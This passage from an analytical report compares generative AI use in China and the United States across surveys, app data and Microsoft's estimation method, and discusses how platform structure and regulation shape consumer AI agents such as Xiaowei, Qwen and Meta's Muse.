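| China | CNNIC, via Newsgd | June 2025 | Everyone | Generative AI | Survey | 36.5% (515 million) |
| China | CNNIC, via Xinhua | December 2025 | Everyone | Generative AI | Survey | 42.8% (602 million) |
| China | CNNIC, via Yicai Global | Mid-2026 | Everyone | Generative AI | Survey | Over 50% (over 700 million) |
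| China | Microsoft | Second half of 2025 | Ages 15 to 64 | A visit to one of 19 AI services | Windows data, scaled up | 16.3% |
| China | QuestMobile | September 2026 | Mobile internet users | AI-native apps, monthly | App data | 43% (546 million) |
| China | QuestMobile | September 2026 | Mobile internet users | AI inside other apps, monthly | App data | 50% (639 million) |
| China | QuestMobile | September 2026 | Mobile internet users | Phone makers' AI, monthly | App data | 61% (783 million) |
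| China | S&P Global | Published 2026 | Online adults | AI tools, past year | Survey | 89% |
| US | Microsoft | Second half of 2025 | Ages 15 to 64 | A visit to one of 19 AI services | Windows data, scaled up | 28.3% |
| US | Microsoft | First quarter of 2026 | Ages 15 to 64 | As above | As above | 31.3% |
| US | Microsoft, via IT之家 | Second quarter of 2026 | Ages 15 to 64 | As above | As above | 33.0% |
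| US | Real-Time Population Survey | 2025 | Ages 18 to 64 | Generative AI | Survey | 54.6% |
| US | Pew | February 2026 | Adults | Chatbots | Survey | 49% |
| US | S&P Global | September 2025 | Internet users | AI tools | Survey | 46% |
| US | SSRS | 2026 | Adults | An AI platform, past week | Survey | 65% |

Only Microsoft and S&P Global cover both countries, and they disagree about which is ahead. Microsoft puts the United States 12 points ahead in late 2025, and S&P Global puts China 43 points ahead. The S&P Global samples probably overstate Chinese use, for the reasons in the previous section, and Microsoft's estimate probably understates it.

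### CNNIC's survey

CNNIC has surveyed internet use since 1997 and publishes two reports a year. Its *第54次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2024) acknowledges guidance from the industry ministry, the internet regulator, the statistics bureau and the Communist Youth League. CNNIC's figures are official statistics from a government that also sets targets for AI use, which is a reason for some caution. But QuestMobile, a private firm with its own data, finds a user base of similar size.

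CNNIC has traditionally interviewed people by telephone and defined an internet user as a resident aged six or over who went online in the past six months. If it applies the same six-month period to AI, someone who asked a chatbot one question in that time counts as a user, and its total would include many people who don't use AI regularly.

The survey's main advantage is that it covers any product on any device, so it can count a retiree who talks to Doubao on a phone. The survey probably misses some use of AI embedded in other products, when people don't recognise it as AI.

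In the CNNIC series, the number of users rose by 266 million in the first half of 2025, the months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Growth slowed to 87 million in the second half of the year and was roughly 100 million in the first half of 2026.

### How Microsoft builds its estimate

Microsoft calls its measure AI User Share. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, sum it up as a product of three numbers:

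AI User Share = share of Microsoft's users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

The full calculation has five steps.

1. **Count AI users on Windows.** Windows computers and tablets send usage data to Microsoft unless their owners opt out. The researchers drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month, then work out what share of the rest visited at least one of 19 AI services.
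2. **Correct for opt-outs.** Where fewer people than average share their data, the researchers blend the country's result with the global average. If a country's opt-in rate is half the global average, half of its figure comes from the rest of the world.
3. **Estimate how many people have a computer.** They divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share, which gives all computers and tablets, and divide that by the population aged 15 to 64. They then convert the result to a scale on which the country with the fewest devices gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1.
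4. **Add phones.** They multiply the desktop share by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, which comes from the analytics firm StatCounter. If that ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they use the regional average instead.
5. **Remove double counting.** They add the desktop and mobile shares and subtract the overlap, on the assumption that using AI on a computer and using it on a phone are statistically independent. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the same people probably do both, which would make the total slightly too high.

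To estimate the number of users, Misra and colleagues multiply the share of people who use AI by the number of people aged 15 to 64. Microsoft's later reports also list internet penetration among the adjustments, but the formula in the paper has no separate term for it. Instead, the paper gives a second figure for people with internet access, which is 16.7% for China, compared with 15.4% for everyone of working age.

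A single visit during the period is enough to count as AI use, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains, and the 90-minute rule covers everything a person does on the computer, not just AI. The result is easily mistaken for the number of people who use AI daily, which is how MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) describes it. The measure also counts work use along with private use, so it is not strictly a measure of consumer AI.

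An example with invented numbers shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose that 20% of computer users in each of two countries visit an AI service. The first country has plenty of computers, so its device factor is 1, and its mobile traffic is 0.8 times its desktop traffic. The estimate is then 20% of people on computers and 16% on phones, or about 33% overall when people who use both are counted once. The second country has a device factor of 0.4, and its mobile traffic is 1.5 times its desktop traffic. Its estimate is 8% on computers and 12% on phones, or about 19% overall.

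Computer users in the two countries are equally likely to use AI, yet the method puts the first country 14 points ahead. That gap may be correct if people without computers use AI less, but the method assumes they do. It estimates phone use from general web traffic, without any observations of what people do with AI on their phones. Misra and colleagues say that such assumptions are difficult to validate. These assumptions seem especially doubtful for China, because StatCounter measures visits to websites and Chinese users do much of their browsing, shopping and chatting inside apps.

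### What Microsoft misses in China

Four of the 19 services are Chinese: DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen (an earlier name for Qwen) and Xiaowei. Xiaowei is probably an older Tencent voice assistant. It can't be the new WeChat assistant, because the list dates from 2025. Doubao, Yuanbao and Kimi are missing.

The omissions are large enough to see in the totals. Misra and colleagues equate a 20% share with more than 195 million users, which implies a working-age population of about 975 million. The 16.3% share for late 2025 is therefore about 159 million users across all the tracked services, but Doubao alone had 315 million monthly users in March 2026. The New Year promotions in between explain part of the difference, but probably less than half.

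Leaving out Doubao also distorts the trend. The paper finds that China's share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek's release in January 2025, while the American share stayed at about 25%. Some of the added users were surely new to AI. But Doubao users who tried DeepSeek would also have been counted as new, and would have appeared to give up AI if they later went back to Doubao.

That could help explain why the Chinese figures disagree. The paper gives a three-month average of 20%, but its country table gives 15.4% and includes data going back to late 2024, before DeepSeek became popular. The American lead is therefore either 5 or 11 points, depending on which of the paper's figures are used. Microsoft's next report put China at 16.3% for the second half of 2025, still well below 20%. People may have left DeepSeek for apps that Microsoft doesn't track, or the half-yearly figure may still include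 older months. A real fall in Chinese AI use seems the least likely explanation, because CNNIC's count grew by 17% between June and December.

Microsoft's coverage of some countries is thin even for the services on the list. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft has limited data for Russia, Iran and "partly China". The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Microsoft lacked consolidated data for all three. But Microsoft has enough data for the United States to publish estimates by state and county in *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*.

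China's published figures are almost the same as the world average, at 15.4% against 15.1% in the first half of 2025 and 16.3% for both in the second. If few Chinese users share their data, the opt-out correction would move China's figure towards the world average. But the match could equally be a coincidence, because the device and phone steps come after the correction and would change the figure again.

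Later editions don't seem to have fixed any of this. The report for the first quarter of 2026 still refers readers to the 2025 paper for its method. Its ranking covers only 25 economies and leaves out China, but its growth figures give a rough upper limit for China's share. It lists the fifteen economies whose AI User Share grew fastest since the first half of 2025, and the slowest of those grew by 24.6%. If Microsoft considered China for the list, China's share must have grown by less, which puts it below about 19%. CNNIC counted half the population as using generative AI a few months later.

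Microsoft probably undercounts Americans too. The Star reports that its data only partly covers Apple devices, and its US figure of 31.3% for the first quarter of 2026 is far below the 49% of adults who told Pew in February that they use chatbots. But the undercount looks much larger in China, where CNNIC's figure for December 2025 is 2.6 times Microsoft's, while Pew's US figure is 1.6 times Microsoft's. So most, and perhaps all, of the twofold American lead in Microsoft's data comes from limits on what Microsoft can observe.

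Other measures that rely on American products have the same weakness. Misra and colleagues mention a World Bank ranking of countries by visits to ChatGPT's website per internet user. Because ChatGPT is unavailable in mainland China, that ranking is a very poor measure of AI use there.

### App data and American surveys

QuestMobile tracks app use directly, so its figures don't depend on people's memories. But it reports 1.28 billion mobile internet users, about 155 million more than CNNIC's count of 1.125 billion for all internet users. This is most likely because QuestMobile counts devices, so a person with two phones appears twice. If its AI totals are inflated by the same proportion, its 546 million users of AI-native apps are closer to 480 million people.

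Its three categories overlap by an unknown amount, so the total is uncertain. At least 783 million people, or 61% of mobile internet users, used some kind of AI in September, because that many were in the largest category. If the categories overlapped as little as possible, every mobile internet user would have used AI. CNNIC's 700 million falls between the counts for AI-native apps and phone makers' AI, which is roughly what we would expect from a survey that misses some embedded use.

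No American firm publishes an equivalent set of totals, so the US figures come mostly from surveys. The surveys in the table range from 46% to 65%, and sampling error explains little of that spread. The margin of error is about 1.4 points for a simple random sample of 5,119 adults, the size of Pew's, and about 3 points for a sample of 1,000.

Recruitment accounts for some of the disagreement. Pew and NORC invite people at random, mostly from lists of home addresses, while many commercial surveys rely on people who signed up to answer questions online and are probably more comfortable with technology. Wording also matters, since Pew's 49% is for chatbots, a narrower category than generative AI or AI tools. SSRS gets the highest figure even though it covers the shortest period, a single week, probably because its definition is wider and includes business use.

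### A share of whom?

Much of the apparent American lead disappears when both countries' users are divided by the same population.

CNNIC calculates the share of AI users among everyone in China, including infants and people who are offline. Its figure of 602 million users at 42.8% implies a population of 1.41 billion. News reports sometimes misstate the denominator. TechNode's *China's generative AI user base hits 515 million, doubling in H1 2025* (2025) describes the 36.5% for June 2025 as a share of internet users, but 515 million is about 46% of China's internet users. Microsoft made a similar mistake in its report on 2025, which says that AI use reached 16.3% of the world's population, although the measure covers only ages 15 to 64.

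China's rate of AI use depends on which group its 602 million users are measured against. They are 43% of the population and 54% of internet users. If 85% of them are aged 15 to 64, which is only a guess, those users make up about 52% of working-age people.

The American figure of 54.6% is about 12 points above CNNIC's 42.8% for China, but it covers only people aged 18 to 64, who make up about 61% of Americans. Users in that age range are about 33% of all US residents, almost 10 points below the Chinese figure. Counting younger and older users would raise the American share.

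The ranking then depends on how many of those younger and older people, who make up 39% of the American population, use AI. About 8% of them would have to use it for the United States to match CNNIC's figure for June 2025, and about 24% to match the one for December. The American survey was taken between those dates, and a rate between 8% and 24% is plausible for a group that includes babies, teenagers and pensioners. On this comparison, the two countries were about level in 2025.

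Pew's survey allows a more recent comparison and includes older people. Adults are about 78% of the US population, so 49% of adults is about 38% of all residents. For the US to reach the 50% that CNNIC reported for China in mid-2026, more than half of Americans under 18, including infants, would have to use chatbots, which is unlikely. But Pew ran its survey in February, American use was still growing, and CNNIC's definition covers more than chatbots. China may have moved slightly ahead by this measure, though the different definitions could easily produce a gap of a few points.

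Whether to divide by the whole population depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how willing people are to use AI should leave out those who are offline. A company that sells subscriptions cares about adults with money to spend. Any comparison should use the same population for both countries, but most don't.

### A different leader for each kind of use

A third view is that Americans lead in the deliberate use of chatbots, while China leads in the use of AI inside other apps, so each side of the debate is right about the kind of AI it considers. This would explain why Microsoft, which tracks visits to AI services, finds so few Chinese users, and why people who visit China are impressed by its use of AI.

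The main evidence for this view is S&P Global's finding that embedded AI is more common in China than in South Korea or India, but supporting it would also require a comparison with the United States.

A rough comparison doesn't show much of a Chinese lead. QuestMobile's 639 million users of AI inside other apps are about 45% of China's population, or 40% after allowing for people with two phones. The 60% of American adults who read AI search summaries are about 47% of all US residents, counting no users under 18. Including other features, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp and Instagram, would raise the American figure. But reading a summary that appears unasked is a weaker kind of use than asking a shopping app's assistant to find a jacket, and QuestMobile's total probably includes both kinds.

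The American lead in chatbots is also smaller than it looks. Pew found that 24% of American adults use them daily, which is about 19% of all residents and roughly equal to the estimate for the three largest Chinese assistants. Adding American teenagers and the growth since February would put the United States ahead, while adding Yuanbao, Kimi and Xiaowei would raise China's share. The United States probably still leads, but perhaps by only a few points.

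When measured against the same denominator, China and the United States look similar in total use, embedded use and, to a lesser extent, daily use. Only Microsoft and S&P Global show a large gap, and each has a known weakness that biases its result toward the gap it found.

The third view could still be right about more specific uses. China may well lead in ordering food or paying through an assistant, and the United States in long work sessions with a chatbot on a computer, but no one has measured either in both countries. China has more AI users in total under any definition. It has over 700 million, about twice the population of the United States.

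### A survey that would settle the count

A good survey would put the same questions to random samples of residents in both countries in the same month. It would have to interview people by telephone or at home to include those who are offline, because a sample of internet users leaves out a fifth of China's population. It would also need the same age range in both countries, and starting at 15 would cover most teenagers without the difficulty of interviewing young children.

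The wording of the questions would matter more than the sample. The interviewer would name or show particular products, such as Doubao, Qwen and the assistant in WeChat in China, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search summaries in the United States, instead of asking whether someone uses AI. For each product, people would say whether they used it yesterday, in the past week or in the past six months, whether it was for private life, work or study, and whether they chose to use it or it simply appeared. Asking about all three periods would let researchers compare the answers with daily app counts, SSRS's weekly figure and CNNIC's total.

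Researchers could also ask users whether the AI had completed a task, such as a booking or a payment, and what it cost. Their answers would test the claim that China is ahead in agents, which the existing totals can't do.

People misremember how often they use their phones, so researchers could record the app use of a few hundred volunteers in each country for a month and compare the logs with their survey answers. If Chinese respondents forget using AI built into other apps more often than Americans do, the researchers could correct the main results.

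A sample of about 2,100 people in each country could be enough for this. The margin of error on the difference between two rates near 50% would be roughly 3 points, assuming simple random samples. Real samples are less efficient, so 4,000 or 5,000 people, about the size of Pew's sample, would be safer. It would be cheaper for CNNIC and Pew to add the same three or four questions to surveys they already run.

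## Platform structure as an explanation

The most common explanation for a Chinese lead in AI agents is that a few Chinese companies own most of what an agent needs. To order dinner, an agent has to identify the user, find a restaurant, pay and arrange delivery. CFR contrasts Tencent and Alibaba, which provide much of this themselves, with the United States, where different companies run these services. An American AI company has to negotiate with those companies or send its agent to their websites, which may block it.

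Platform structure is an explanation of what agents can do and may have little to do with how many people use AI. China and the United States have similar shares of AI users when measured on the same population base, so there may be no overall gap for platform structure to explain.

The claim also exaggerates what the Chinese companies own. Alibaba has shopping, food delivery and travel services, but its affiliate Ant Group runs the payment app Alipay. Tencent owns WeChat and WeChat Pay but depends on other companies to deliver food. Restaurants are mostly independent of both. "Fragmented" describes American food delivery better than American online shopping, since Amazon has its own customer accounts, shop, warehouses and delivery vans.

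### One coffee order, three assistants

钛媒体's *小微灰度的第130天* (2026) describes ordering coffee through Xiaowei, WeChat's assistant. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so its details need some caution, although much of it paraphrases Tencent's developer guidance.

To order coffee through Xiaowei, WeChat's assistant, a user holds down the app's search box and asks for an Americano with less ice. Xiaowei interprets the request with WeLM, the WeChat team's own model, and uses DeepSeek's model for some harder questions. It then chooses a coffee chain's mini program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, and opens it at the order confirmation page. The user confirms the order and pays with WeChat Pay.

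For this to work well, the coffee chain has to rebuild its mini program as separate functions, such as finding a shop or placing an order, and write instructions for combining them. Shops and drinks need ID numbers so the AI doesn't have to guess which one the user means. The mini program's replies to the AI also need careful wording. If a reply contains only an instruction to show a card, and not what has happened so far, the AI may skip the step where the user confirms the order.

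Alibaba controls more of the ordering process in Qwen. When a user orders coffee, Alibaba's model interprets the request, its delivery service has the menu and the user's address, and its couriers bring the drink. The remaining weak points are physical, as the New Year rush for bubble tea showed.

Meta launched Muse, a free personal agent, in September 2026. Muse has its own computer in the cloud and uses a browser there to open pages, log in, fill in forms and click buttons, as the commentator 思想钢印 explains in *中国互联网最成功的地方，可能恰恰是AI Agent最大的麻烦*. *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that users have to trust Muse with their passwords, inbox and payment method. If someone asks Muse to order from a coffee chain's website, Meta controls only the agent, while the chain controls the menu and the checkout, and the customer's bank can still ask for a security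 code.

The table shows who controls each step of an order for delivery.

| Step | Qwen | Xiaowei | Muse on a chain's website | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | Alibaba | Tencent, sometimes with DeepSeek's model | Meta | Wrong shop or drink |
| Customer account | Alibaba | Tencent | Coffee chain | A login code or face check stops the agent |
| Menu and order page | Alibaba's delivery service, or the chain's own agent | Coffee chain's mini program | Coffee chain | The chain has not connected, or its site blocks agents |
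| Payment | Ant Group's Alipay | Tencent's WeChat Pay | Chain's checkout and the user's bank | The page times out, or the agent skips the confirmation |
| Making the coffee | Coffee chain | Coffee chain | Coffee chain | The shop is too busy or out of stock |
| Delivery | Alibaba's couriers | The chain or a delivery company | The chain or a delivery company | No courier is free |

Reviewers have seen Muse fail at some of these points. 思想钢印 describes a test in which Muse completed nearly every step of renewing a Girl Scouts membership, but the payment page timed out and the tester had to pay by hand. In another test, Muse could not get past the insurance details when booking a medical check-up and suggested phoning the clinic. Neither test involved ordering a meal, but takeaway websites have the same kinds of forms.

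An agreement with a seller avoids many of these problems. Bussey (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse can now shop for groceries through Gopuff* that since November Muse users have been able to order groceries and household goods inside a chat from the delivery company Gopuff, which can deliver them in 15 minutes. Gopuff sells from its own warehouses, so Meta needed only one partner for the stock, the order and the delivery. Ordering a meal from a particular restaurant still requires the cooperation of that restaurant or of a delivery app that lists it.

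### Alibaba's and Tencent's record

Alibaba started with its own services, connecting Qwen to Taobao, Alipay and its travel site Fliggy in January 2026 so that people could shop and book trips from the chat. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Qwen as the centre of Alibaba's effort to add agents across its consumer services.

Since then, most of the additions have come from outside the company. In June Alibaba let other businesses, including KFC, Luckin Coffee and the tea chain Mixue, run branded agents inside Qwen (Wu, *Qwen opens platform to third-party AI Agents*, 2026). Airlines joined too, according to Li's *Alibaba opens Qwen to KFC, Luckin Coffee, and airlines* (2026). In August Alibaba launched an open platform for developers, with partners from more than ten sectors. One of them, the courier company SF Express, has an agent that remembers a user's address and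 arranges a delivery on request (China Economic Review, *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers*, 2026).

In September Alibaba began offering agent software to phone makers (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*). By October it was preparing Qwen Go, an assistant for chores such as claiming compensation for a delayed flight or getting a refund, according to TechNode's *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026).

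So Alibaba, the most integrated company in China, also has to persuade outside companies to work with it, as Meta does. Owning a delivery service and a travel site gave it a head start, but people want to buy from companies it doesn't own, such as Luckin for coffee and airlines for flights.

Tencent has moved more slowly. Caixin's *China Tech Giants Battle to Build the Ultimate AI Concierge* (2026) reports that Tencent's assistant, Xiaowei, arrived in late June, when some WeChat users noticed two green dots in a corner of their screens. By late October, Tencent listed 16 places in WeChat where people could open the assistant, and outside testers had found 28. The main button was still available only to some users.

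Tencent gives developers two ways to connect a mini program. The easy way is to tick a box that lets WeChat read the program's source code and the AI operate its pages directly. The other is to rebuild the program, as in the coffee example. Rebuilt programs must score at least 80 on service, interaction and performance and at least 60 on how many situations they cover. According to 钛媒体, Tencent was not yet accepting rebuilt programs for review in late October, and its evaluation tool was down for an upgrade.

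A few large companies gained access earlier. The travel company Ctrip had connected by mid-April, and the first announced testers also included JD.com, the delivery company Meituan, the ride-hailing company Didi and KFC. Reviewers found Xiaowei fairly good at short tasks, such as ordering a coffee or checking an order, but clearly worse at tasks with more than three steps.

Smaller developers have reasons not to connect their mini programs to Tencent's AI. Tencent warns that the AI will not recommend or use unconnected mini programs, but it hasn't published how the AI chooses among the connected ones. If the AI operates a program's pages without showing them to the user, the developer may also lose the advertising views that fund the program. WeChat uses its own version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic for connecting AI to other software. If other platforms do the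 same, a restaurant chain will have to write a separate set of instructions for each assistant.

One experiment does depend on having everyone in the same app. TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature* (2026) reports a limited test in which one person's Xiaowei assistant can contact a friend's. The assistants could, for instance, find an evening when both friends are free. Meta could try something similar in WhatsApp, so this advantage comes from owning a messaging app and is not unique to China.

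### American agents on other companies' sites

In July 2025, OpenAI released an agent in ChatGPT that could use websites through its own browser. That September, it added a checkout that let users buy from participating Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. CFR calls the agent's launch underwhelming and presents it as an example of the friction that a fragmented market causes.

The platform-structure explanation looks weaker after Muse's success. The American internet was just as fragmented in September 2026, yet Muse passed ChatGPT to become the top app in Apple's App Store ten days after its launch, PYMNTS reports. 中财网's *微信小微加速落地 个人AI Agent重构消费入口* (2026) summarises broker research that put Muse at more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada after a month and a half, or about 2.6% of the two countries' population. Muse probably benefited from better models, being free and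 Meta's enormous audience, none of which depended on Meta owning a delivery company.

OpenAI's newer agents, called dots, began as a product for work. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that dots launched on 29 September for paying ChatGPT users only, and that chief executive Sam Altman expected to make a mass-market version "someday". Each dot has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives more everyday examples, such as a dot noticing that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and starting a refund request once the user approves.

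*US and China take different approaches to AI agents* (Capelouto, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Meta built their assistants first and then had them use other companies' sites. The approach appeals to at least one Chinese company. In November, *ByteDance is reportedly working on its own AI agent* (Bell, 2026) reported that ByteDance wanted to compete with Muse.

It is hard to tell how much Americans buy this way. 中财网 reports that a quarter of Muse's users shop with it every week, which would be about 2.5 million people. But 思想钢印 put Muse's use at just over 2 million prompts a week in late September. The shopping figure is plausible only if use grew quickly in October or if "shopping" includes asking for advice.

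The number is much lower at the delivery app DoorDash. Cross (2026), in *DoorDash AI Agent Orders Total Several Hundred*, reports that outside AI agents have placed only several hundred orders since the app began accepting them. DoorDash handled nearly a billion orders in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so agents account for less than about one order in a million. Cross writes for a small news site, and DoorDash may not recognise every agent that orders through a browser, but even a large undercount would leave agents with a tiny share of DoorDash's business.

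DoorDash has done better with its own assistant, Ask DoorDash. Orders through it are worth nearly 50% more than orders without AI, although people may simply use it for larger orders. At the end of September the company also introduced an agent that takes orders through Apple's iMessage. Americans can therefore already order dinner through an integrated assistant, since DoorDash has the menus, saved cards and couriers, but it won't arrange the rest of their evening.

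### Shops that block agents

American companies can also refuse to deal with outside agents. The best-known dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction that kept the assistant out of its customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August.

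The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the shopper is the one accessing Amazon's site, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The federal law against hacking punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under California law failed on the same reasoning.

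The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On 10 September it left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has gone back to the lower court, and Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service.

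The ruling may not help the agents most Americans have heard of. It depends on Comet running on the shopper's own machine, while Muse and dots run on cloud computers that contact a shop's servers directly. A court could decide that the AI company is the one accessing the site when those agents are used. The ruling also doesn't require shops to make their sites work for agents. *Why Muse May Never Need Ads* (MBI Deep Dives, 2026) reported in October that Amazon had already blocked Muse, and the dispute was still unresolved.

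Amazon's refusal to let outside agents use its shop supports the platform explanation, because an American agent that can't use the country's largest online shop is less useful. Alibaba can guarantee that Qwen works on Taobao because it owns both. But Amazon could make the same guarantee for its own assistant, so the obstacle only affects agents from other companies and would not stop an American shop from offering its own.

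### China's walled gardens

The main objection to this explanation is that Chinese platforms are closed to outsiders too. China's largest apps have long been walled gardens, platforms that block rivals' links, payments or software.

ByteDance ran into this problem with a phone it released with the manufacturer ZTE in December 2025. The phone's Doubao assistant could operate apps as a person would, for example to order food or book concert tickets. WeChat and then Taobao restricted it. A second version came out in September 2026 with only a few outside partners, including the ride-hailing company Caocao, according to 思想钢印. He asks why the owners of big apps would give an agent control over how customers reach them. Security is also a reasonable explanation for the restrictions, since an assistant that can press any button on a phone can also send money. The dispute closely resembles the one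 between Amazon and Meta.

思想钢印 argues that the American internet suits agents better than the Chinese internet does. Many American services started before smartphones and still offer everything on their websites. Browsers work much the same way on all of them, so an agent that can use one site can use most others. China moved to mobile apps earlier and more completely. Meituan's website, for instance, has little more than company information and a link to download the app. Inside the apps, agents have to get through separate account systems, face recognition and codes sent by text message.

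He also thinks Muse became popular because American services are inconvenient. Judging from App Store reviews, its most common use was email, which people in China use much less. One reviewer had it work through 12,000 unread messages. These reviewers are a poor sample, but his point is reasonable. An agent is more useful when the chore it replaces is unpleasant, and ordering coffee in WeChat was already easy.

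Even so, he expects China's agents to start slowly and do better later, because an assistant in WeChat could combine contacts, payment and mini programs. He agrees with CFR about the potential of super apps but disagrees about how much of it companies have already realised.

The Chinese government has tried to open the platforms before. Until 2021, people could not open a Taobao link directly in a WeChat chat. Taobao also did not accept WeChat Pay. In 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) ran a campaign against such barriers, and in September it told the large platforms to stop blocking one another's links. WeChat soon let users open outside links in one-to-one chats. Taobao began accepting WeChat Pay only in September 2024.

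CFR takes the campaign as a sign that regulators could eventually require platforms to work with one another's agents. That is possible, but it would be harder than requiring them to allow links, because a person who follows a link to a rival's page can still be shown advertisements and other products, while an agent can read the page and act on it without showing it to anyone. Slow progress on payments suggests that an order to admit agents would take years to have much effect, unless the platforms found it profitable to comply.

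Some platforms show signs of opening without such an order. Chang reported that Tencent made a deal with phone makers in June. Huawei is asking app developers to let their agents communicate with its own, which avoids the conflict ByteDance caused by having its assistant tap through other companies' apps. Both arrangements depend on agreements between companies, as Muse's link to Gopuff does.

### Does integration bring in new users?

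The platform explanation combines two advantages that are easy to confuse, though a company can have one without much of the other. One is distribution, the ability to put an assistant in front of people who already use the company's products. The other is integration, which lets the assistant complete tasks because it has access to payment, shops and delivery.

Distribution helps attract users, but American companies also have many ways to reach them. Google can promote Gemini through Android and its search engine, and Meta can promote Meta AI in its own apps. ChatGPT built its huge audience without a super app, payment network or delivery service behind it, so existing distribution isn't essential for a good product that arrives early.

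The evidence that integration attracts users is much weaker, and most of the counterevidence comes from China. Chinese AI use surged in 2025, before Alibaba connected Qwen to its shopping and travel services and before Tencent began testing Xiaowei, so neither can explain the surge.

The ranking of Chinese assistants also suggests that links to other services don't explain how much people use an assistant. Qwen has the closest links to shopping, payment and food delivery, yet Doubao has far more users, and people open DeepSeek much more often than Qwen even though it has no shopping or delivery services. Qwen also lost users over the summer, while KFC, Luckin and many other partners were joining.

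If being able to order and pay were a major reason to take up AI, Qwen should be doing better than this, even though the comparison isn't entirely fair to it. Qwen's New Year promotion attracted many people who came for a cheap drink, and their leaving probably explains some of the later decline. Doubao also benefits from ByteDance's video apps. And how often people open an app is a poor measure of the value of each visit, since someone who books a holiday in Qwen may need it only once a month.

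Xiaowei may turn out differently, because WeChat combines integration with the best distribution in China. But even if all 30 million of Xiaowei's daily users had been new to AI, they would have raised the share of China's population that uses AI by only about two percentage points. Most were probably already using Doubao or something similar.

Integration therefore seems more likely to change what existing users do than to create new ones. The Wire China reported in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were tailoring agents to people who already used their platforms. If this is right, the share of people who use AI could be the same in both countries even if Chinese users rely on it for far more meal orders and bookings. The difference would appear in the number of completed orders.

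Tencent is in a good position to measure both effects because it is giving Xiaowei to WeChat users in stages. It could choose at random who gets the assistant next and compare them with users still waiting. If integration creates new AI users, a larger share of the group with Xiaowei should use any AI assistant. If it mainly helps existing users, that share should be about the same in both groups, but people who already used AI should complete more tasks with it if they have Xiaowei.

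The experiment would need about 10,000 people in each group, a tiny share of WeChat's users, to have a good chance of detecting a two-point rise from 50%. Tencent can't see who uses Doubao, so it would need a survey or app data from a firm such as QuestMobile. It would also have to count all the orders people place, with and without AI, because someone who asks Xiaowei for the coffee they used to order by hand isn't buying anything new. Tencent should count discounted orders separately.

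Meta could do the same with Gopuff by offering the link to a random half of its American users, including people who have never tried Muse. If the link attracts new people, more people in that half than in the other should start using Muse. If it only makes Muse more useful, the extra grocery orders will come almost entirely from people who already had Muse. Distribution would be the same for both halves, so Meta could attribute the difference to the link.

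## Regulation and state promotion as an explanation

CFR credits the Chinese government with speeding up the use of AI agents, but companies also need official clearance to launch a chatbot in China, which no American company needs at home. Both points are accurate because the government has several kinds of AI policy. It promotes AI with targets and subsidies, which should increase the number of users, but it also restricts what AI products may do, which should reduce it. The government keeps most foreign products out as well. The effect of this is harder to predict, since people lose access to ChatGPT while Doubao and Qwen lose a strong competitor.

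### What the AI Plus targets count

The Chinese government announced AI Plus in March 2024 and in August 2025 set targets of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) applies these percentages to AI agents and "new generation smart terminal devices", which are devices with AI built in, such as phones, computers and cars, rather than to the share of people who use AI. Cheung, in the eMarketer report *Data Drop*, describes the targets as partly about "genAI adoption rates", but someone who asks DeepSeek questions every day on an old laptop might not count towards them.

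It is also unclear what the percentages are shares of. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that there is no guidance on how officials will measure them. The base could be new phones sold, devices in use, households or companies. Phone makers' AI already reaches 61% of China's mobile internet users, according to QuestMobile, so a measure based on phones could pass 70% just because people replace their old handsets. A count of people who regularly let an agent do chores would be far lower. Chongqing's municipal government has promised to pass 70% in 2026 and 80% in 2027, ahead of the national schedule, but without a definition nobody could check whether it had succeeded.

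Local subsidies, like the grants for OpenClaw businesses, mostly go to organisations. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) offers vouchers for renting computing power, using AI models and buying training data. Applicants must be organisations operating in Shanghai, and they can't use the vouchers to buy from their own affiliates. The vouchers may lower developers' costs and so lead to more or better apps, but that would take time, and the 2026 vouchers came after most of the growth in use.

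### The agent opinions of May 2026

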